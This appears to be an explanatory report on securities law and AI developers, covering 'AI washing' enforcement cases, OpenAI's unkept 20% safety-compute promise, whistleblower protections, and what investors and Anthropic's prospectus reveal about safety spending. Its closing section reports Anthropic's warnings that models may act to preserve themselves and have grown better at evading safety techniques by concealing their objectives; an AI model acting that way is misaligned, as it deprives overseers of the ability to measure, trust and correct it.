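| Nate (2025) | Its app completed online purchases without human help | Contract workers placed the orders; the founder raised more than $42 million | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges; founder pleaded not guilty |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, firms that manage or advise on other people's money. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) explains that the SEC charged them under the law that governs advisers, so the cases did not test Rule 10b-5. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

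The SEC (2024) accused Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment software company Joonko, of lying about customers, job candidates and revenue. The Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* gives the amount raised as $27 million. Lawyers at Orrick saw the case as an expansion of AI enforcement to private companies (Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*). The case is a poor guide to how courts will treat claims about AI, though, because inventing customers would be fraud at any company.

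Presto is more relevant, because it was a listed company and its statements concerned what the AI did. The SEC found that Presto at first used another company's technology in restaurants without telling investors. Presto later switched to its own version, which relied heavily on workers abroad. The SEC imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and its finances were weak.

The Nate case is the clearest example of AI washing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports the government's allegation that the shopping app's automation rate was "effectively zero", while its founder, Albert Saniger, claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the real rate and had staff prioritize investors' orders so they would go through smoothly. Bloomberg Tax's *App CEO Lured $42 Million From Investors With Bogus AI, SEC Says* (2025) reports that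 Nate used contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere.

Quinn Emanuel calls Nate the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle. In June 2026 the civil and criminal cases were both still at an early stage, and a conference in the criminal case was due on 5 November. If Saniger goes to trial, a court will have to decide how much human help a company can use and still call its product automated. Even a conviction would leave many questions open, because the alleged gap between claim and reality is so wide.

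Paul Roberts ran Kubient, an advertising technology company that told investors in its stock market listing that its AI had caught far more fraud than rival products. According to the SEC, the company had analysed no real data to support this. Roberts pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case about the company's accounts and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

### New cases and priorities in 2026

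AI cases in 2026 have mostly involved small companies and outright scams. In May the SEC sued a Texas trader over a $12.3 million scheme that allegedly used fake AI trading bots (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says*, 2026). In September it brought cases over fake AI stock trading schemes that cost hundreds of small investors more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

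The August settlement with GenesisAI, a private start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products, is more relevant to AI developers. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, although its marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The SEC alleged only negligence, because it said the company and its founder should have known the projections had no reasonable basis. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 without admitting the allegations. A company that makes an optimistic forecast while selling shares can therefore face an SEC case even if it believed the forecast.

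On 17 April, criminal prosecutors published an indictment of the former chief executive and former finance chief of a larger company, iLearningEngines, which sold what it called an AI platform for education and training. Insurance Journal (2026) reports ten counts, including securities fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, the latter of which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that prosecutors are interested in companies that present themselves as AI businesses even when the alleged misconduct is conventional accounting fraud.

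The SEC is bringing fewer cases overall. The total fell from 583 in the 2024 financial year to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). In the first half of the 2026 financial year, the agency brought five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* calls this the lowest first-half figure in at least 16 years.

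The agency's leaders present the fall as a choice of quality over quantity. The SEC (2026) emphasises fraud, serious harm to investors and charges against individuals, and it charged at least one person in two-thirds of its standalone cases in the last financial year. Its account of the previous year, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), adds that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, so the low totals may partly reflect unfinished investigations.

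AI remains a stated priority for the SEC, which created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists AI washing among the unit's concerns. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) links this scrutiny to investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies fund their own customers or suppliers. Woodcock named no company, and his reported remarks were about accurately disclosing material information and potential risks in general. They did not mention safety budgets.

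### Shareholders' lawsuits

Shareholders have brought more AI-related class actions as the SEC has slowed down. In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 15 AI-related cases among the 121 securities class actions filed in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. "AI-related" is a broader label than AI washing, so the count does not show how many companies were accused of lying about their technology.

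These lawsuits concern some very large companies. InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that they made up 13% of the main group of cases but almost three-quarters of alleged investor losses. The index behind the loss figure measures how far a company's market value fell when the alleged truth came out. It does not estimate what investors could recover, since share prices fall for many reasons at once.

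A lawsuit's first major test is usually the defendant's motion to dismiss, and the outcome often depends on how specific the company's statements were. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio ruled that investors could not sue Upstart, an online lender, over its most general praise for its AI model, but could sue over its statements about how well the model adapted to changes in the economy. Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, agreed in 2025 to pay $39 million to settle a lawsuit over similar statements about its pricing algorithm.

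The iLearningEngines case shows that intent can be much harder for private investors to prove than for prosecutors. In March 2026 a court permanently dismissed the investors' class action. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented the former chief executive, the court found that the investors had not adequately alleged a misstatement, intent or a loss caused by the alleged fraud. Prosecutors published their indictment of him three weeks after the firm announced the dismissal. They still have to prove their charges, but they could use subpoenas to get evidence that the investors could not.

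### When companies have misled investors about safety

Claims about safety can count as securities fraud in other industries. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing then assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although the company had already decided to redesign a flight control system involved in the crash. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had negligently misled investors.

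Massey Energy, a coal company, had boasted about its low accident rate before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Shareholders alleged that its internal figures were much worse. A court allowed their claims to proceed, and the case later settled for $265 million.

General statements of values are much harder to challenge in court. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a lawsuit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had allegedly broken, because the code expressed aspirations and did not promise that everyone would comply. A developer that says it "takes safety seriously" could use the same defence. The defence would not cover a published test result or a stated share of the budget spent on safety, because investors can compare those numbers with the company's records.

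The Boeing and Massey cases both followed fatal accidents, which made it obvious that safety mattered to shareholders. A plaintiff suing over safety spending might have to show that investors cared about it before anything had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

The best-known promise about safety spending came from OpenAI. On 5 July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to look for ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this work over four years.

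Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. These accounts are credible, but outsiders have no records of how OpenAI divided its computing power.

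The promise was about the future, so a court deciding whether it was false would ask what OpenAI intended in July 2023. The wording also gives OpenAI several possible defenses. If OpenAI meant a total over four years, it could have provided most of the computing near the end, and only about a fifth of the period had passed when the team closed. The promise also covered only computing secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, the original 20% would equal 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counted.

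A later statement that OpenAI was keeping the promise would be easier to challenge. If an executive told investors in early 2024 that the team was receiving its 20%, while internal records showed 3%, that would be a false statement about the present.

**Was the promise material?** A fifth of a leading developer's computing power is a large amount, but an investor interested only in returns might have been pleased to learn that the company was using it for products instead. On that view, the promise made the shares look less valuable than they were, so it would have hurt sellers rather than buyers. Buyers would need to show that the promise mattered to OpenAI's prospects in some other way, for example by helping it recruit researchers, win cautious customers or avoid an accident.

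Kahn's report is weak evidence that OpenAI intended to deceive, because the company may have changed its plans by the time it refused requests in late 2023, when demand for ChatGPT was growing fast and chips were scarce. Much stronger evidence would be a computing budget from before the announcement that left no room for the promise, or a message in which an executive admitted that the figure was only for publicity.

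**Was there a connection with buying or selling shares?** OpenAI published the promise in a blog post that was partly a recruitment notice. Courts interpret the required connection broadly and do not require the company itself to have been selling. In early 2024, outside investors bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a valuation of at least $80 billion. If the material given to those buyers repeated the promise, the connection would be strong. Section 17(a)(2) would fit less well, because the employees received the money from that sale and OpenAI's next big fundraising round closed in October 2024, after the reports had appeared.

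Reliance and loss would be the hardest things to prove in a private lawsuit. Each investor would have to show that the promise influenced their investment decision. OpenAI's valuation also kept rising after the truth allegedly came out, reaching $157 billion in October 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026. An investor whose shares have multiplied in value would struggle to show any loss.

The time to bring a case is also running out. Investors normally have to sue within two years of when they could have discovered the facts, and the press reports are from May 2024. The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties, so its deadline for the original announcement would be July 2028. The SEC would not have to prove that investors relied on the promise or lost money, but it would still need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2023. On the public evidence, a fraud case over the promise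 looks weak.

### What would make a stronger case

In a hypothetical case, a listed developer states in its annual report that it used 20% of its research computing for safety last year. Its internal records show 4%, and the finance chief saw them before signing the report. The company also tells investors that large customers choose it for its safety work. When a newspaper publishes the real figure, two of those customers leave and the shares fall by 15%.

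Here the statement is about the past, so the safe harbour for forecasts would not apply. The records contradict the statement, and an executive knew it was false. Investors could use the presumption of reliance because the shares trade on an exchange, but they would still have to separate the effect of the false figure on the share price from the effect of any other bad news that day.

Now suppose the company reached 20% by counting half the computing used for training that made its models both safer and more useful. The figure might be defensible, but it could still be a half-truth if investors would assume it covered only dedicated safety research. The company could protect itself by publishing its definition next to the figure or by leaving the figure out.

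No regulator is known to have brought a case over how much an AI developer spends on safety. The closest cases concern how well products work. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of exaggerating how reliably its AI scanners detected weapons at places such as schools. The same year, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about how rarely its medical AI made serious errors. In both cases, the authorities could compare the claim with the product's performance. To prove that a claim about spending was false, they would need the developer's internal records or an employee willing to describe them.

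### Protecting employees who talk to the SEC

Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on the wording of an agreement alone, without showing that anyone stayed silent. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission.

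The rule also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. An award is 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. According to WilmerHale, the SEC awarded over $158 million to 65 people in the last financial year, so giving up the right to an award can remove a strong reason to come forward.

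In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up their rights to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also objected to clauses that banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure terms.

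If the agreements contained those terms, the complaint would be easier to prove than fraud over the 20% promise, because the SEC would not need to show intent, a false statement or a loss. A separate policy allowing reports might not be a complete defence. The investment firm D. E. Shaw told its staff they could contact regulators, but it left restrictive wording in its agreements for some time afterwards and paid $10 million in 2023.

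The rule protects reports of possible securities law violations, not all safety concerns. It would cover an employee who reports that executives gave investors a false account of a model's tests or of the computing its safety team received, but not one who tells the SEC only that they think the model is dangerous.

The complaint has had no known outcome. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether it investigated OpenAI or found a violation.

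## What investors in private rounds are told

Investors in a private developer usually see accounts, forecasts and contracts that the public does not. If all the investors are accredited, the main private-placement exemptions let them and the company decide what information to share, though the fraud rules apply to whatever the company tells them. By contrast, an SEC rule can entitle employees who receive shares to the company's accounts. Some of this material has leaked or come out in court, but no publicly known document from a private round shows what a developer spends on safety.

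### The documents

The table shows common practice, which varies from deal to deal.

| Document | Who sees it | Audited? | Confidentiality | Where a safety budget could appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch deck | Investors considering the round | No | Sometimes only a "confidential" label | Slide on how the company will use the money |
| Offering memorandum | Investors invited to buy | Often includes audited accounts | Terms that forbid copying or sharing | Planned use of the money; risk factors |
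| Data room | Investors close to a decision, with their lawyers and accountants | Annual accounts usually; budgets and forecasts no | Signed agreement | Departmental budgets, staff lists, computing plans |
| Reports under information rights | Shareholders above an agreed size | Usually the annual accounts only | Clause in the shareholder agreement | Budget for the coming year |
| Lender documents | Banks and credit funds | Usually the annual accounts only | Clause in the loan agreement | Cost forecasts |
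| Staff tender offer | Employees deciding whether to sell shares | Varies | Terms of the offer or of employment | Summary accounts; risk factors |
| Rule 701 disclosure | Employees receiving shares | Only if a suitable audit exists | Passwords and confidentiality terms | Notes to the accounts; information on risks |

A pitch deck is a short slide presentation of a company's plans. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic deck that proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. A deck could divide such a sum between training and safety research, but the company chooses the headings to attract money.

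An offering memorandum is longer and resembles a prospectus. Companies often use one to sell bonds to large institutions, while many share sales rely on a brief term sheet and a detailed contract. OpenAI's 2018 term sheet became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI advised investors in a box at the top to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The terms also let OpenAI put all its cash flow back into research and related expenses without owing its investors anything. Investors who accepted those terms could hardly insist on a particular split between safety and other research.

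The data room, a secure website where the company posts its contracts, accounts and budgets, is the most likely place to find a figure for safety spending. Investors use it to check the forecasts they heard in the pitch, and they can ask for missing documents. A developer that budgets by department would probably have a line for its safety team, but the team's computing might be in a different budget.

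After the deal closes, the largest shareholders still receive information under the shareholder agreement. The standard version from the National Venture Capital Association, an industry body, gives "major investors" annual and quarterly accounts and next year's budget. People who invested through a pooled vehicle communicate with its manager and may hear nothing from the developer. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain records, including board minutes and papers prepared for the board, which could include a safety budget the directors approved. However, private companies often ask employees to waive this inspection right.

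Lenders mainly want to know whether the borrower can repay. They typically receive regular financial statements and a promise that the company will stay within limits, such as a minimum amount of cash. In June 2025, while xAI was raising debt, Bloomberg reported that the company had told investors it expected to use up about $13 billion that year. A lender could assess that total without knowing how much of it would go to testing Grok.

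In a staff tender offer, the company or outside investors offer to buy employees' shares at a set price. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. A tender offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, but the tender offer rules do not require a private company to provide any particular set of financial statements. Since the employees are selling, their main worry is that the price is too low.

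### Accounts for employees

Rule 701 lets private companies pay staff in shares without registering them. If a company issues more than $10 million of securities under the rule within 12 months, it must give the recipients a summary of the share plan, information about the risks, and accounts that normally cover two years and are no more than 180 days old. A developer that grants each researcher $1 million of shares would cross the limit with its eleventh grant in that period.

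The company must then give the disclosure to everyone who bought shares under the rule in those 12 months, including those who bought before it crossed the $10 million limit, so it has to predict when it will cross it. The deadline depends on the type of award. Employees with share options must get the documents before they use the options to buy shares, which may be years after they joined. Employees with restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, must usually get the documents before the units are granted.

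A company that already has a suitable audit must provide the audited accounts, but the rule does not require a company to commission one. SEC staff allow passwords and confidentiality terms as long as employees can read the documents without much trouble.

Google broke the rule before it went public. The SEC found that the company issued more than $80 million of options over about two years without giving employees the required financial statements, partly because it thought revealing its finances would help competitors. Google settled in 2005 without a fine. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, paid $160,000 in 2018 for a similar breach. These penalties are small, but a company that loses the exemption may also have to offer to buy back the shares.

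Even full compliance would not show how much a company spends on safety, because the accounts follow the same standards as those of listed companies and can report research spending as a single total. Employees may have a better idea than outside investors of roughly how many people work on safety, and could use that and the total to estimate safety spending. Their confidentiality terms would usually stop them from publishing the estimate.

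### Leaks and court exhibits

OpenAI's finances have leaked repeatedly. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, used the company's disclosures to shareholders to report revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025. It also reported that OpenAI had burned $2.5 billion in cash, largely on research and on running ChatGPT.

A fuller leak followed in June 2026, when Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported figures from audited documents that the *Financial Times* had also verified. Research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training models. That leaves $8.59 billion for researchers' pay and everything else. Safety work could be in either part, and the published figures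 do not list it separately.

Audited figures can mislead without the notes that explain them. The headline loss Zitron reported, $38.5 billion, was much larger than OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion, mainly because of a noncash charge of $41.55 billion for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and similar items. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the leak took the view that "it's hard to know what to think".

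Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents they would never publish. Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, and the exhibits included emails, messages and grant records from the company's early years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with about $30 million in 2017 (Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026)). Even 1% of that for safety would be $500 million, but Brockman's reported testimony gave only the total.

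The evidence in a trial depends on the legal claims. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and ABC News quotes the judge telling lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits, according to a report carried by AM 870 The Answer. A lawsuit over a false claim about safety spending would be more likely to reveal the safety budget, because the parties would have to argue about the amount spent.

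### What partners' filings show

Listed companies that invest in a private developer, or sell to it, must report what is material to their own shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds that listed it among their holdings.

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake by the equity method, so it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. This cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Outsiders can divide that amount by Microsoft's share to estimate OpenAI's loss. Microsoft put its stake at about 27% after OpenAI reorganised that October, or 32.5% excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. A 27% stake implies a quarterly loss of about $11.5 billion, and a 32.5% stake implies about $9.5 billion, before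 any adjustment for Microsoft's own tax.

This method can easily go wrong. In the next quarter, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income, after reducing it by $939 million a year earlier. OpenAI was still unprofitable, but the reorganisation had reduced Microsoft's percentage stake, and accounting rules treat such a reduction much like a sale of part of the stake at the new, higher valuation. Microsoft later called the result a "dilution gain" in its accounts.

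In its report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion. The revenue includes both cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, so it does not measure computing costs alone.

SpaceX's prospectus revealed Anthropic's largest known contract, a computing deal worth $1.25 billion a month, five months before Anthropic published its own filing. The payments run until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). They total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.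 Cape Fear Advisors found in published correspondence that the SEC's staff later asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement itself as a material contract.

Partners do not always name the developer. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. Its SEC filing referred only to "a customer", but its press release about the same financing named Anthropic.

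These filings are useful for estimating computing costs because a few listed companies supply most of the computing, but they are unlikely to show safety spending. A cloud provider bills for the use of its machines whether the customer is training a model or testing it for dangerous abilities, and no partner has to report the salaries of a developer's safety researchers. Many outside testers are non-profits, government institutes or small private firms, which do not file with the SEC.

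### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Unaudited figures can differ widely even for revenue, which has a detailed accounting standard. On 29 September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the difference to sales through cloud companies.

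Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $30. Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $30 as a cost, whereas OpenAI, for certain partner sales, counts only the $70 it receives. The profit is the same under either method. Mills reports that both methods comply with accounting standards, since the right one depends on factors such as which company controls the relationship with the customer. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two developers.

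It is still unclear who produced it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects the conflicting accounts:

- The *Financial Times* attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors.
- A source told The Information that it came from one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.
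- Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event.

An investor needed to know the starting revenue and what it included, as well as the growth rate, because growth of 70% takes $41 billion to about $70 billion but $29 billion to only about $50 billion. An earlier report had put annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August. That figure included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

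The error, if it was one, made OpenAI look cheaper to investors. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, they would have been paying 20 times annualised revenue on the higher figure and 28 times on the lower. Shares in listed AI companies fell after the correction (Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, a figure that had been reported as fact ten days earlier.

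*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. Mills adds that the profit it later reported to investors left out the cost of paying staff in shares. A developer that gave investors an unaudited figure for safety spending would have even more freedom, because it would also decide what counts as safety.

### Public benefit statements and tax returns

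OpenAI's operating business has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since October 2025. At least every two years, Delaware law requires such a company to give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

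A board that chose safety spending as one of its standards would have to report facts about it. But the board can choose other standards, such as the number of models tested, and the law does not require an auditor to check the result. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI's first statement is due by October 2027. If OpenAI has listed its shares by then, its stockholders will include members of the public, and the statement will be very hard to keep private.

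Stockholders can sue the directors of an unlisted public benefit corporation for failing to balance the required interests only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $25 billion. After a listing, shares worth $2 million would be enough.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, must make its annual tax return public. In the early years the nonprofit did the research itself, so the return covered the whole laboratory. The Verge's list of exhibits includes the 2016 return, which reported 52 employees and about $13 million of revenue, and listed building a safety team as an accomplishment. By the following year the nonprofit had 99 employees and about $33 million of revenue. The form requires a charity to give the cost of its largest programmes, so safety would have its own figure only if OpenAI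 reported it as a separate programme.

Since 2019 most of the work has taken place in the for-profit business, and the nonprofit's return does not itemise that business's spending. The return could still become a good source on the foundation's grants to outside safety researchers. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from risks of AI. A charity's return names the US organisations that received more than $5,000 and gives the amount and purpose of each grant. Readers will be able to add up the safety grants, though slowly, because the return for 2026 is not due until May 2027 and the foundation can extend that to November.

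### Whether investors would ask

Some people argue that large investors do not need public reports because they can bargain for whatever they want to know. The revenue episode gives this view some support, since investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic got a figure designed for it, even though it then confused everyone else. Investors have also bargained over safety. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review powerful models before release, which gave Microsoft a say in decisions that a budget figure would reflect only indirectly.

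Investors who have the power to ask about safety spending may still have little reason to, because cutting it can raise their expected returns, as the earlier example of a $4 trillion disaster showed. Investors also compete for places in popular rounds, and a fund that makes awkward requests may lose its place to one that doesn't. OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion suggests that investors in its current round have more leverage than usual, but they may prefer to use it to get a lower price.

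Investors also differ in their reasons for asking about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large round, a $124 million raise in 2021. He had reasons beyond profit to ask about safety. Smalera lists the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as leaders of the $65 billion round in May 2026. Such firms generally have a duty to seek a return on the money they manage for others, so they would ask about safety mainly if they thought it affected that return.

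The leaks do not show whether any investors ask for the safety budget. Journalists look for revenue and losses, so a departmental safety budget could have been in a data room for years without making the news. The biggest investors could probably get the figure, and most have probably not made it a condition of investing. An investor who got it would normally have to keep it confidential. If a fund refused to invest because a developer had halved its safety budget, another fund could take its place without the public hearing about the cut.

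## What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026, making public the accounts that its private investors had to negotiate to see. The filing is a good test of whether a listing exposes safety spending, because Anthropic presents itself to investors as committed to safety and has no rocket or advertising business mixed into its figures. On the cover, the company describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. The filing contains useful totals and frank warnings, but it is unclear whether it contains a figure for safety spending.

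### Revenue, costs and an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. About 99% of the net loss came from outside the company's operations, mostly from revaluing the instruments it had used to raise money, including notes that investors could convert into shares.

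Suppose an investor lends a start-up $1 billion in return for a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the start-up's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth about $3 billion. The start-up then records a $2 billion loss because the note it owes the investor has risen in value, even though it has paid out nothing. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's notes effectively converted already and counts the company as profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

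The operating figures are more useful to someone interested in safety. Revenue and the operating loss imply operating costs of about $17 billion, of which about $8.9 billion, or 52%, was for computing and infrastructure. That category groups costs by what Anthropic bought, so the total doesn't show how much computing was used to train models, serve customers or test for dangerous abilities. Operating costs also include staff pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

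Anthropic updated the filing a week later with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, which adds unaudited third-quarter results. First-quarter results can be calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year. The safety budget in the last row of the table is invented and set at 5% of costs.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
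| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| 5% of operating costs | $0.32 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.88 billion |

Costs grew so much in six months that a safety budget would have had to rise by about 170% to keep its share of the total. A hypothetical budget that stayed at $0.32 billion would have fallen from 5% of costs to 1.8%. The public could not have made this calculation before the filing. If Anthropic now volunteers a safety figure, or one leaks, readers can compare it with a reliable total.

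The filing also lets outsiders check what the company told private investors. Anthropic had projected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, and the amended filing shows $974 million.

The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs. It had rented $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

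The donation charge, a cost with a social purpose, received its own figure because it was big enough to help turn a profit into a loss. Safety spending that grew in step with everything else would not need the same explanation, but a sudden change might. In the second quarter, a safety budget of just over 9% of costs would have equalled the operating profit, so a company with margins this thin could move from loss to profit by cutting safety work.

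### Whether the filing puts a number on safety

It is unclear whether the registration statement or its amendments disclose Anthropic's safety spending, its safety headcount or the share of its computing used for safety. Mowshowitz, who was looking for signs of what Anthropic would pay for safety, lists no such figure among his ten main takeaways. Nolan's report on the third quarter doesn't mention one either. This is only weak evidence that the figure is missing, because Nolan was writing about the overall results and Mowshowitz skipped many passages he considered technical or routine, where a safety headcount could easily appear.

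A figure for safety spending could appear in several parts of a prospectus. The SEC requires a company to describe its workforce where this is material, including any workforce measures that management focuses on in running the business. If Anthropic's managers had a target for safety staffing, it might belong there. Safety costs could also appear in the note on segment expenses if the chief executive regularly receives a report of them as a separate and significant item. Or the company could choose to mention the amount when it describes its research.

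A count of safety staff would be less informative at Anthropic than at most companies. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If a model does work that a researcher used to do, the cost moves from salaries to computing. The safety team could shrink while the amount of safety work grew, or it could keep its size while product teams took most of the computing. Readers would need both the headcount and the amount of computing used for safety work to tell what had happened.

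### Warnings about the models

Anthropic devotes about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not put appropriate safeguards in place. It also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", either because their goals differ from what their designers intended or because they act to preserve themselves.

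Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. It also acknowledges incidents during testing and says attackers have used AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware.

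Alphabet's AI risk factor, by contrast, uses only conditional wording, even about harmful content its models have already produced. Anthropic's approach is more informative and probably safer for the company. Admitting that a model has hidden its aims helps prevent the kind of lawsuit that Alphabet and Facebook faced over hypothetical warnings, though investors could still object if Anthropic had left out a specific and serious incident.

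Anthropic's warning about measurement also affects how to read a safety budget. If models become harder to test, a developer could keep safety at a constant share of its costs and still know less about each new model than about the last one. Investors therefore have a reason to ask about test results as well as spending.

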